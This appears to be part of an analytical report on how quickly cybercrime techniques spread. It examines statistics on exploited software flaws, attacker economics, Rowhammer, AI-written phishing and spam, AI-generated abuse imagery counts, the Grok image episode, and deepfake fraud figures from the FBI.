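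The latest EPSS figure is much lower. Empirical Security (2026), the company that trains the model, said when it announced version 5 in May 2026 that attackers ever exploit only about 1 in 40 published flaws. That can't be right by the earlier definition, because one-fortieth of the 318,000 flaws now listed is about 8,000, and the sensors had already recorded attacks on 12,243 (3.8% of today's list) by the end of 2022. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* also mentions exploitation activity for 12,000 flaws a month.

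The 1 in 40 figure probably comes from an accuracy test. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives 0.025 as the score for random guessing. In such tests, that score normally equals the fraction of flaws that attackers exploited during the test period, so 1 in 40 is probably the rate for a short period.

The shares are even lower under stricter standards of evidence. Root Evidence (2026), a security start-up, counted only flaws on the lists of confirmed exploitation kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck (2026) calculated how many of the flaws published in 2025 were exploited by the end of that year.

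| Source | Flaws in the denominator | Evidence of exploitation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | 192,035 published by the end of 2022 | An attempt seen by a sensor since July 2016 | 6.4% |
| Empirical Security | Over 318,000 published by May 2026 | Probably activity during a short test period | 2.5% |
| Root Evidence | 253,912 published from January 2018 to mid-July 2026 | A confirmed report | 1.5% |
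| VulnCheck | Those published in 2025 | A confirmed report by the end of 2025 | 1% |

Even the exploited flaws seldom led to widespread attacks. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of them never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% affected more than one in ten. If 5% of the 6.4% of published flaws that were exploited became that widespread, that would be about 1 in 300 of all published flaws.

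These shares could serve as the base rate for new attack techniques, because the denominator includes the failures. But a flaw is much narrower than a technique, and a technique can be widely used even if attackers never exploit most of the flaws it applies to. SQL injection is one technique, and by the end of 2022 the catalogue listed 8,790 flaws of that type. If attackers exploited 6.4% of them, they left more than 8,200 unexploited, yet Root Evidence finds SQL injection among the leading types of exploited flaw since 2018.

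Another difference makes the flaw figures overstate how often techniques take off. A single recorded attempt is enough for a flaw to count as exploited, but a technique counts as taking off only when it reaches 5% of attacks. The catalogue also omits business email compromise and ClickFix, because they rely on deceiving people and need no software flaw. The shares are good evidence that criminals leave most opportunities unused, but they don't give the probability that a particular technique will spread.

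### Why attackers keep their old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that attackers ignore most flaws because new exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) take effort and often add few victims. Their model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, but not spies who pursue a particular target.

The attacker starts with an exploit that works. The number of computers it can reach falls as their owners install patches:

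N(t) = Nθe^(−λt)

Here N is the total number of computers, θ is the fraction with the flaw, and λ is the rate at which owners patch it. A new exploit has a large upfront cost C, but its main benefit is access to computers that the old one could not reach. If θ′ is the fraction that the attacker could reach with both exploits, the best time to add the new one is

T* = (1/δ) ln(C/r − δ(θ′ − θ)N/(λ + δ))

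where r is the revenue per computer and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. A higher cost delays the switch, and a larger number of new victims brings it forward.

Suppose an exploit reaches 100,000 computers, each worth $1 to the attacker. Exploiting another flaw in the same version of the same program would cost $20,000. Almost every computer with one flaw also has the other, so the second exploit would reach only 2,000 more computers and lose the attacker $18,000. Later, when patches have reduced the number of computers the first exploit can reach to 10,000, an exploit for a newer version that reaches another 60,000 is worth its cost.

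Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records they collected in July 2013 from the antivirus company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million rows paired an earlier attack with a later one on similar computers. The later attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one until the gap between them reached about 800 days. At a gap of 1,000 days, about 20% of later attacks used the same flaw. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in an earlier version of the research titled *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, estimated that an exploit lasts two years.

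The data also supported the prediction that attackers use only one exploit per software version. The main exception was Internet Explorer 7, for which they used two. The code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to produce. The model predicts that attackers will add an exploit when it takes so little effort.

Criminals also relied on a small number of exploits. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, ready-made packages for attacking visitors to a web page, typically contained only three or four. But sellers introduced new exploits more often than mass attackers seem to have switched to new ones. In the market studied in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), new exploits typically appeared about 175 days apart, and sellers became faster over time.

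An 800-day interval is hard to explain with a constant patching rate. Even if owners took a year to patch 90% of vulnerable computers, fewer than 1% would remain unpatched after 800 days. Attackers may have relied on a small group of computers that nobody updates. Some old malware may also have kept attacking without anyone choosing to reuse it, much as abandoned Coinhive scripts stayed on websites.

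Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, such as a shortage of people able to write reliable exploits. Their simplest regressions explain at most 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. The evidence that attackers reuse exploits for long periods is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so to avoid work. The attacks studied took place more than a decade ago.

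### Attacks that don't pay at scale

Most internet users get through each year unharmed, even though nearly everyone has some weakness in their defences and security advice often assumes that one weakness is enough for an attacker to succeed. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by considering an attacker who targets everyone at once. Such an attacker can't look for each person's particular weakness, and the attack has to make money on average across all the targets, including the many who lose nothing.

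In their example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose each name costs $1 to find, and one in 10,000 opens an account containing $2,000. The attacker spends $1 million and steals a total of $200,000 from 100 accounts. The 100 victims look like easy targets afterwards, but the attacker has lost $800,000.

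The same calculation shows how lower costs can make an unprofitable technique attractive. If software could find the names for 10 cents each, the attack would cost $100,000 and make a $100,000 profit. *Security* (2018) similarly attributes mass attacks to ease of exploitation and a consistent way to make money.

The argument doesn't apply to a criminal who has already picked a rich victim. An hour of research makes sense if it might lead to a $1 million transfer, which is why some business email compromise gangs study a company's payments before they write. A forecaster also rarely knows how much an untried attack would cost or how often it would succeed, so the argument is better for explaining why so many techniques fail than for identifying which ones will.

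### Rowhammer

Many researchers have studied Rowhammer, but no criminals are known to have used it. The attack reads memory so rapidly that charge can drain from neighbouring rows of the chip, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In 2014, researchers described the effect and found it in 110 of 129 memory modules.

Working attacks soon followed. *RowHammer* (2019) recounts how Google researchers used the effect in 2015 to give an ordinary program control of the operating system's core. Other researchers found that 18 of 27 phone models were vulnerable and showed that an attacker could use JavaScript, the language of web pages, to take over a vulnerable server remotely.

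*Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020) found no evidence that anyone had used Rowhammer in a real attack. Five years later, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, still knew of no case outside academia. A successful attack could have gone unnoticed, but Rowhammer clearly hasn't become a common criminal technique.

One likely reason Rowhammer has not spread widely is that it is hard to automate. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers software that tried seven Rowhammer tools without expert help. It changed bits in memory on 93 of 822 computers, or 11.3%. The software first had to work out how each computer spreads data across its memory chips, and it did so on only 45% of the computers. The tools that worked on DDR4, a common type of memory, also needed a setting that usually requires elevated privileges. An attacker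 who already has those privileges has much less need for Rowhammer.

The study concludes that criminals would be interested in an attack that works on 10–20% of computers. But a Rowhammer attacker must change a bit that gives useful access, not just any bit. A fake login page works on almost any computer and needs no knowledge of its memory chips. Criminals have little reason to adopt Rowhammer unless it becomes much easier to use or the alternatives become much less effective.

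### Faster exploitation of new flaws

Attackers now exploit some new flaws sooner, although they still ignore most of them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes a widely cited average for the time between a patch's release and the flaw's first exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, the latest figure in Mandiant's 2026 report. A negative number means exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice-president Kutscher (2026) describes exploitation before a patch as routine.

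The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7 days. The series also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so, like a list of famous surges, it can't show how often attackers exploit flaws.

Median delays, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, are much longer. Using VulnCheck's data, Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. That share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

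Root Evidence puts the median time from patch to exploitation at 116 days for 2026 up to mid-July. That figure excludes flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, which partly explains why it differs from Mandiant's average. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a much shorter median, which fell from 8.5 days to 5, but it measures the time before a flaw joined CISA's list, so it also depends on how quickly CISA adds flaws.

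A rapid increase in published flaws can shorten the median time from publication to exploitation even if attackers are no faster. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of flaws in the first six months after publication and another 1% in the next six. If each half-year brings 10,000 new flaws, attackers exploit 100 recent flaws and 100 older ones. If the latest half-year brings 14,500, they exploit 145 recent flaws and 100 older ones, so the median falls.

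The number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Garrity calculates that newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of newly published ones, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers can therefore exploit a few flaws faster while still ignoring the great majority.

Mandiant also sees different attackers than Allodi and colleagues studied. Its figures come from investigations of targeted attacks, many of them by spies. The three flaws it encountered most often in 2025 were in business server software, and attackers used all three before patches existed. In one case, criminals claiming to belong to CL0P exploited Oracle's software and demanded money from Oracle's customers. Developing a new exploit is easier to justify when one flaw gives access to many large companies.

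No one has isolated AI's contribution to the faster pace. Mandiant found in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that attackers used AI to work more productively, but it does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Rapid7 lists AI, automation and the trade in stolen access as causes of faster attacks, but does not separate their effects. The work-averse model predicts that attackers will replace old exploits sooner if AI makes new ones much easier to write.

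Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help and confirmed that 14 had been exploited, or 1.3%, close to the overall ratio. This suggests that attackers were no more attracted to AI-discovered flaws than to others, but it doesn't show how often criminals used AI to write exploits. The result is also early, because Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a large AI-assisted search for flaws, in April 2026, and Garrity's exploitation figures stop at the end of June. Since the median delay is 80 days, attackers would not yet have exploited many of the flaws published that spring.

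## Phishing and spam written by AI

Email provides the best record of criminals' use of AI, because security companies keep malicious messages from before chatbots existed and can compare new ones with them. In one data series, AI's share of spam grew for two and a half years and reached at least half by April 2025. In another, AI wrote fewer than 5% of the phishing emails that employees reported each month up to November 2025, but 56% of those reported in December showed signs of AI. The two series cover different emails and use different tests for AI, so they disagree less than they seem to.

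### Detectors calibrated on old emails

Nobody can tell for certain whether a language model wrote a particular email. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, therefore used emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to measure a detector's false-positive rate. People wrote almost all malicious email then, so any of those emails that the detector flags as AI-written is almost certainly a false alarm, and the fraction it flags is its false-positive rate.

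Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They also generated emails with AI to see how many each detector missed.

Suppose a detector flags 2% of old emails and catches 80% of those known to be AI-written. If it flags 41% of this month's spam, the true share p satisfies

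0.80p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.41

which gives p = 50%. The raw count is too low here because the detector misses more AI-written emails than it wrongly flags. The researchers likewise treat the results of their most precise detector as minimums: in April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages in their data.

The old emails can't correct for later changes in how people write or for improvements in AI models. Sublime Security, an email-security company, quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as AI text becomes more like human writing. If that happens, detectors would miss more and more AI-written emails.

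Even if the 51% figure is correct, it applies only to a particular set of emails. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* notes that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. It describes the data as unsolicited and malicious email, so some of the spam may be advertising rather than fraud. People writing legitimate emails also started using AI. Mimecast ran its own detector on emails without selecting for malicious ones, and it also found that AI's share had risen.

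Some early estimates had no baseline. KnowBe4's *Analysis of Phishing Emails Shows High Likelihood They Were Written By AI* describes a method from the security company Abnormal that coloured a word green if it was among a language model's ten most likely choices. The method treated a mostly green email as AI-written. But "Your password will expire in 24 hours" is predictable whoever writes it, and measuring how often the method was wrong would require testing it on emails that predate AI writing tools.

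### The pace in Barracuda's data

News reports on Barracuda's chart fill in some of the path between the first and last months. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, gives the most detail:

| Date | AI-written spam | AI-written BEC |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| July 2023 | Rising steadily | Spike to just above 10% |
| March 2024 | Sharp jump | |
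| From July 2024 | Up and down | |
| April 2025 | 51% | 14% |

The log-odds of zero are undefined, so a slope over the whole period needs an assumed starting share. These are the results for two possibilities, with a ceiling of 100%:

| Assumed share in November 2022 | Spam: k per month | Spam: 10–90 time | BEC: k per month | BEC: 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 27 months | 0.10 | 46 months |
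| 0.1% | 0.24 | 18 months | 0.18 | 25 months |

On either assumption, AI use in spam spread about as fast as leak threats did in ransomware, or somewhat more slowly. The BEC figure is much less certain. Measured from the spike in July 2023, k is at most 0.018 per month, and going from 10% to 90% would take at least 20 years. Starting from a spike makes later growth look too slow, but starting from zero gives too much weight to the first few months of experimentation.

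The spam slope also hides the jump in March 2024. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Coker for *AI Now Generates Majority of Spam and Malicious Emails* that the cause was unclear. It could have been new AI models or a change in the types of spam. If senders of one kind of spam already used AI and sent more, AI's share would have risen without anyone else adopting it. AI's share also fluctuated and was highest in April 2025, so AI had only just become dominant in spam and might not have stayed so the following month.

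### Hoxhunt's jump from 4% to 56%

Hoxhunt trains employees to recognise phishing and gives them a button for reporting it, so its data cover emails that got past an employer's filter and that employees then reported. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) puts AI's share of reported threats at a steady 1–4% before December 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026.

For *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), analysts examined samples of emails from November, December and January, looking for signs of AI in each email and on the web page it led to. The November sample was smaller, but its 4% was in line with the higher results from earlier months. One of the main signs was comments in the HTML, the code that controls an email's layout. Language models often label each block of code with a note such as "Main Content", which the recipient never sees. Other signs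 were boxes with a thick left border, rounded buttons, emojis and formal, polished prose.

This method misses AI-written emails that have no such formatting, and it can't detect the use of AI to research victims. It can also flag emails made without AI, because designers also label their code and round the corners of buttons. Hoxhunt could have estimated how often this happens by looking for the same signs in emails from before ChatGPT, but its description of the method gives no false-positive rate or sample sizes.

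The definition may also have changed during the year. Cartier's *AI Phishing Attacks* reports that in early 2025 AI had "fully crafted" between 0.7% and 4.7% of 386,000 malicious emails. The winter figures count emails with signs of AI assistance, which is a looser test, so the comparison with early 2025 is doubtful. A change in definition doesn't explain the jump between November and December, though, if the analysts used the same test in both months.

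When the share rose from 4% to 56%, its log-odds rose from −3.18 to +0.24. This increase of 3.4 in one month was about fifteen times the monthly pace of the leak threat and larger than any monthly increase for attacks reflected off time servers. It is also a clear discontinuity. Even if the share had risen from 1% in January to 4% in November, that trend would have needed 24 months to add 3.4 to the log-odds, so December was about 23 months ahead of that trend.

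It isn't clear what happened after January. Cartier's page, updated on 12 November 2026, gives no later monthly figure. It puts AI campaigns at "close to half of all reported attacks", but it cites the same annual report, and the December and January figures average 48%, so this may not reflect newer data. The page also still includes an older statement that human-written phishing dominates. Other recent data cover the volume of phishing but not how much of it AI wrote. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint's phishing detections had grown 1.5-fold worldwide and 4.5-fold in Europe in a year.

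### Mass adoption, shared templates or sampling

Some evidence suggests that many criminals did turn to AI that winter. Several heads of security told Hoxhunt that a new kind of AI phishing had flooded their companies over the holidays, and January's share was still ten times November's. The lures were also more varied than a single gang with a single story would produce. Of the emails that showed signs of AI, 18.6% promised free phones and similar rewards, 13.1% impersonated banks and other financial companies, 8.3% contained fake invoices and 8.2% posed as the human resources department.

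But a wave of additional AI phishing should have raised the total. If employees reported as many phishing emails not written by AI in December as in November, a rise in AI's share from 4% to 56% means that total reports increased by 118%. If the APWG's December count had risen that much, and October and November had matched the third quarter's monthly average, its fourth-quarter total would have been 39% higher than the third quarter's. The APWG instead counted 853,244 phishing attacks in the fourth quarter, 4% fewer than in the third.

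The comparison isn't conclusive, because the APWG counts phishing websites, and any number of emails can link to the same site. Email campaigns reported to the APWG fell 45%, but email systems had begun to stop users from forwarding phishing messages to such organisations. The figures still suggest that AI-made emails largely replaced older ones.

Shared templates could explain such a quick replacement. Many phishers rent their pages and emails from a service, so when the service redesigns its templates with AI, all its customers change at once. Their emails then count as AI-assisted, even if none of them has ever used a chatbot. *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a 1,380% rise in AI-enabled attacks from one such service, EvilTokens, in 2026. Nothing links EvilTokens to the December jump, but the case shows how one supplier can spread AI to many criminals.

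A single sender can also have a large effect. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails from one invoice-fraud campaign between 3 and 5 August 2026. The emails' code had the same kind of long HTML comments and neatly labelled sections that Hoxhunt's analysts looked for. Microsoft considers these features consistent with AI use but says they don't establish how much of the content AI generated.

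The drop in January also fits a few large campaigns better than lasting adoption. If the number of other phishing emails stayed constant, a fall from 56% to 40% means that the number of AI-made emails fell by almost half in one month. Some of that decline probably came from holiday offers that had gone out of date.

Email filters make it hard to infer from reported emails how much AI-made phishing criminals send. Baker and Cartier note that malicious messages reaching filters had increased dozens of times over since ChatGPT's release, while little AI phishing reached inboxes. The ratio of AI-made to other reported emails rose about thirtyfold in December. Relative to other emails, AI-made ones could have become thirty times as common, or six times as common and five times as likely to get past filters. The AI-made share of phishing is uncertain for the same reason. If filters miss AI-made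 emails ten times as often as others, a 56% share of reported phishing corresponds to 11% of the phishing that criminals sent.

Email filters can change quickly enough to reduce the phishing that reaches users. Cloudflare, which filters email, introduced models to detect phishing disguised as sales messages. Users reported 965 of these messages a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 a day in the fourth.

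Sampling error alone can't account for the jump. Even if analysts had found 4 AI-made emails in a random sample of only 100, the true share in November would very probably have been below 10%. Sampling error is larger if many emails in a sample belong to the same campaign. A thousand emails from ten equally large campaigns contain little more information than ten emails, and the share would rise by ten points if one more of those campaigns were AI-made.

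The most likely explanation is that a few services or large senders began using AI-made templates and filters were slow to recognise them. If so, what reached employees changed suddenly, but that would not mean that half of all phishers adopted AI within a month. Figures for the rest of 2026, broken down by campaign, could confirm or rule this out.

### Claims that AI wrote over 80%

Some security companies reported much higher shares well before December 2025. The best-known figure, 82.6% of phishing emails, comes from KnowBe4, which sells security training. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), an academic survey, repeats it for the period from 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025. The survey describes these attacks as having "incorporated artificial intelligence" but doesn't define the phrase. It also gives a 53.5% increase in a year, which implies the share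 was already about 54% the previous winter.

A broad definition of "written by AI" can make the share of AI-written phishing emails look very high. Suppose that AI wrote 40 of 1,000 phishing emails from scratch and corrected the grammar in another 300. A further 486 differ slightly from one another, and an analyst attributes the differences to AI. The share is 4% if only the emails written from scratch count, 34% if the corrected ones are included, and 82.6% if all three groups are.

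The last group is the most doubtful. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* links AI tools to the large number of malicious files with unique hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes when even one character does, so a simple script could produce files with unique hashes long before ChatGPT. Variation in wording is also weak evidence of AI use. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of text-message scams, found that over 95% resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. It describes AI as a plausible tool for such scams, alongside human workers and cheap phishing kits.

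ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports the security company Kaseya's view that criminals now generate malicious emails with AI by default. Kaseya cited "industry research" that put the share at 83%. This looks like the 82.6% figure rounded up, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

The main estimates measure quite different things:

| Source | Emails in the denominator | What counts as AI | Share |
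|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, April 2025 | Spam that Barracuda detected | Text flagged by a calibrated detector | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues, April 2025 | BEC that Barracuda detected | Text flagged by a calibrated detector | At least 14% |
| Cartier, early 2025 | Malicious emails that users reported | Emails "fully crafted" by AI | 0.7–4.7% |
| Baker and Cartier, December 2025 | A sample of phishing that users reported | Signs of AI in the email or web page | 56% |
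| KnowBe4, winter 2024–25 | Phishing emails | Any that "incorporated" AI | 82.6% |

Hao and colleagues give no figure for ordinary password phishing, so their 51% doesn't contradict Hoxhunt's low share in the same spring. News coverage often missed that distinction. The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025) applied the 51% to "all spam and malicious emails", although AI's share of BEC was only 14%. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* attributed "almost all" of readers' junk mail to AI.

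### Why spam changed before targeted fraud

Spammers gain more than fraudsters from a small improvement in text. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million emails and earns $5,000 because one recipient in 100,000 pays $50. New wording that gets twice as many emails past the filters doubles that income at almost no cost. A business email compromise (BEC) gang that wants $50,000 from one company benefits much less from a better first email, because most of its work comes later.

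The BEC figure may also be low partly because of how it was measured. These frauds often open with short, generic lines, which give a detector very little text to judge. AI could also write the later replies, which a count of opening messages doesn't include.

Barracuda's researchers found that AI-written emails were more formal than human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but conveyed about the same urgency. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). Some of the emails in the 51% may therefore be human drafts that AI polished.

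The researchers also found groups of spam emails that seemed to be rewordings of the same message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send two versions of an advertisement to see which works better. But we can't tell from the emails whether the spammers compared the results. They may have varied the text only to stop filters from recognising copies.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), an experiment with 101 people, 54% of recipients clicked on emails that AI had researched and written without help, the same rate as for emails by human experts. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which tested 7,700 people, AI-personalised emails almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. Each personalised email cost about three cents. The gain was similar whether people or AI had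 written the generic emails, which suggests that the personal details mattered much more than the quality of the prose.

Criminals have made little use of this ability. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-generated emails with real spear-phishing emails (those aimed at particular people) from the APWG's collection. Only 8.6% of the real emails met its standard for personalisation, compared with 75–92% of the AI-generated ones. In 2025, Hoxhunt still found many emails in which a crude template had failed to fill in the victim's details. Some contained "##victimdomain##" in place of the victim's company name.

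The August 2026 invoice campaign resembled targeted fraud but had the volume of spam. Each email seemed to come from the recipient's chief executive and approved an invoice for nearly $50,000 from the software company ServiceNow. Below the approval was an invented conversation between the two companies' executives. The names changed between targets, but the story and invoice numbers stayed largely the same. The template showed signs of AI throughout, but some subject lines misspelled "payment" as "Parment".

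## Synthetic images, voices and video

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Security companies have long predicted a similar surge in fraud using cloned voices and faked video calls, but no official series shows how fast such fraud has grown. The evidence differs partly because the IWF counts files that its analysts can find and examine, while fraud figures depend on victims noticing that AI was involved and reporting it.

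### Counts of AI-generated abuse imagery

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals of 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025 and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together. The 2024 total was therefore about 7,000, and the increase about 15%. Still images and videos moved in opposite directions:

| Period | AI still images | AI videos | Reports with AI material |
|---|---|---|---|
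| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | | |

The IWF counted a third fewer still images in 2025. Its analysts think producers may have switched to video as open-source video models became widely available. The charity warns that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports.

The number of still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025, though the annual totals imply slightly more for 2025. The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, so the monthly average was 2.8 times that of 2025. It was only 1.8 times that of 2024, because 2025 was a low year for still images. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the volume of AI material had already passed the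 2025 total. This is true of still images, but 6,310 is below the 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos.

AI material makes up a much smaller share of the IWF's work than one might expect from these counts. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports, so the 491 with AI material made up 0.16%. If the total was the same in 2024, the share that year was 0.06%. If the share kept growing by the same factor each year, it would take almost four more years to reach 5%.

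AI's share of videos is already higher. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that analysts assessed 63,682 criminal videos in 2025 and that 5.4% were AI-generated. The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025) cites IWF counts of 2 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals gives 11 for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025.

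If the total number of criminal videos was the same in each half-year, AI's share rose from 0.03% to 4.0% and then to 6.8%. The log-odds of that share rose by 1.7 in late 2024, 4.8 in early 2025 and 0.5 in late 2025. The early 2025 jump was a discontinuity equal to about 11 months of growth at the previous rate, though that rate is based on only 13 videos. A forecaster who expected the log-odds to rise by 4.8 again in late 2025 would have predicted a share of 84%.

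These shares may be too low, and increasingly so, because an AI image that an analyst mistakes for a photograph is counted in the total but not as AI. Analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this sign was no longer reliable in 2025.

### Amazon's million reports

American figures show that counts of "AI-related" reports can jump for reasons unrelated to AI-generated imagery. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports of suspected child exploitation from technology companies and the public, received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is 7% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year, enough to pass the takeoff threshold.

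But Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, Amazon had scanned data meant for training AI models and found matches with known images of real victims. None of the company's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material, and some did not concern abuse at all. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately flagged material broadly, which produced many false positives, according to The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

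Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain, still six times the 2024 figure. This matches the 8,400% two-year rise in Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026), which seems to exclude Amazon. The AI-linked share rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2% of non-Amazon reports, an increase in log-odds of roughly 1.8 in a year, which is close to the yearly increase for QR phishing up to 2023.

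Even the smaller total includes many reports that don't involve finished images. Just over 7,000 reports, about one in 3,000 of all reports, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. More than 30,000 others concerned attempts to generate it.

### Grok in early 2026

Apps that digitally undress people in photographs had existed for years, but a user had to find one, save a photo, upload it and often pay. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, removed those steps. At the end of December 2025, users began replying to other people's photos with requests to show the people in them wearing bikinis or even less, and Grok posted the results publicly.

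The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, and that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The number of victims was smaller, since users could request many versions of one photo. Most of the images showed adults, so this surge would barely change the IWF's figures.

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

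The technology to make such pictures already existed, but millions of people now had the tool open next to the photographs. Because the tool was part of X's platform, X could restrict the feature within weeks, much as Microsoft could filter QR codes. No one can similarly restrict copies of an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

### Cloned voices and faked video calls

The first widely reported voice-clone fraud took place in March 2019. The head of a British energy company took a call that seemed to come from his boss at the German parent company, recognised the accent, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software.

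The best-known video case came almost five years later. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the finance director. The employee had doubts until a video call in which the director and several colleagues seemed to appear, all of them faked. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

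Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage. The fake colleagues gave instructions but barely interacted with the employee. The most famous example of live video impersonation was therefore probably prerecorded, and it was otherwise an ordinary business email compromise.

These cases prove that the technique can work and that one success can be worth millions, but they can't show how common it is, since newspapers report this kind of fraud because it is unusual.

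### The FBI's first count

The FBI's report for 2025 has the first official American count of cybercrime complaints that mention AI. The first row of this table covers all complaints, and the others cover some of the crime types in which the FBI describes AI's role:

| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | Share of type | AI-related losses | Share of type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893m | 4.3% |
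| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632m | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $13m | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19m | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30m | 1.0% |

None of these rows covers only cloned voices or fake video. The closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them in 2025. Even if every caller used a cloned voice, voice cloning in these scams would account for 0.02% of all reported losses, or about a fifth of what Arup lost in a single fraud.

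The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that refers to AI. This could include a victim who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform, even if the criminals never used AI. The label also misses victims who don't know AI was used, such as a grandmother who believes a cloned voice was her grandson's. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, but nobody has measured either.

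The breakdown is also incomplete. The crime types in the FBI's AI table add up to 13,496 complaints, leaving out about 40% of the AI-related total. The equivalent gap for all complaints is 24%.

The 2025 figures also cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the FBI's comparison tables for victims aged 60 and over list the AI label as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. An apparent rise from zero to 22,364 would reflect only the introduction of a new category.

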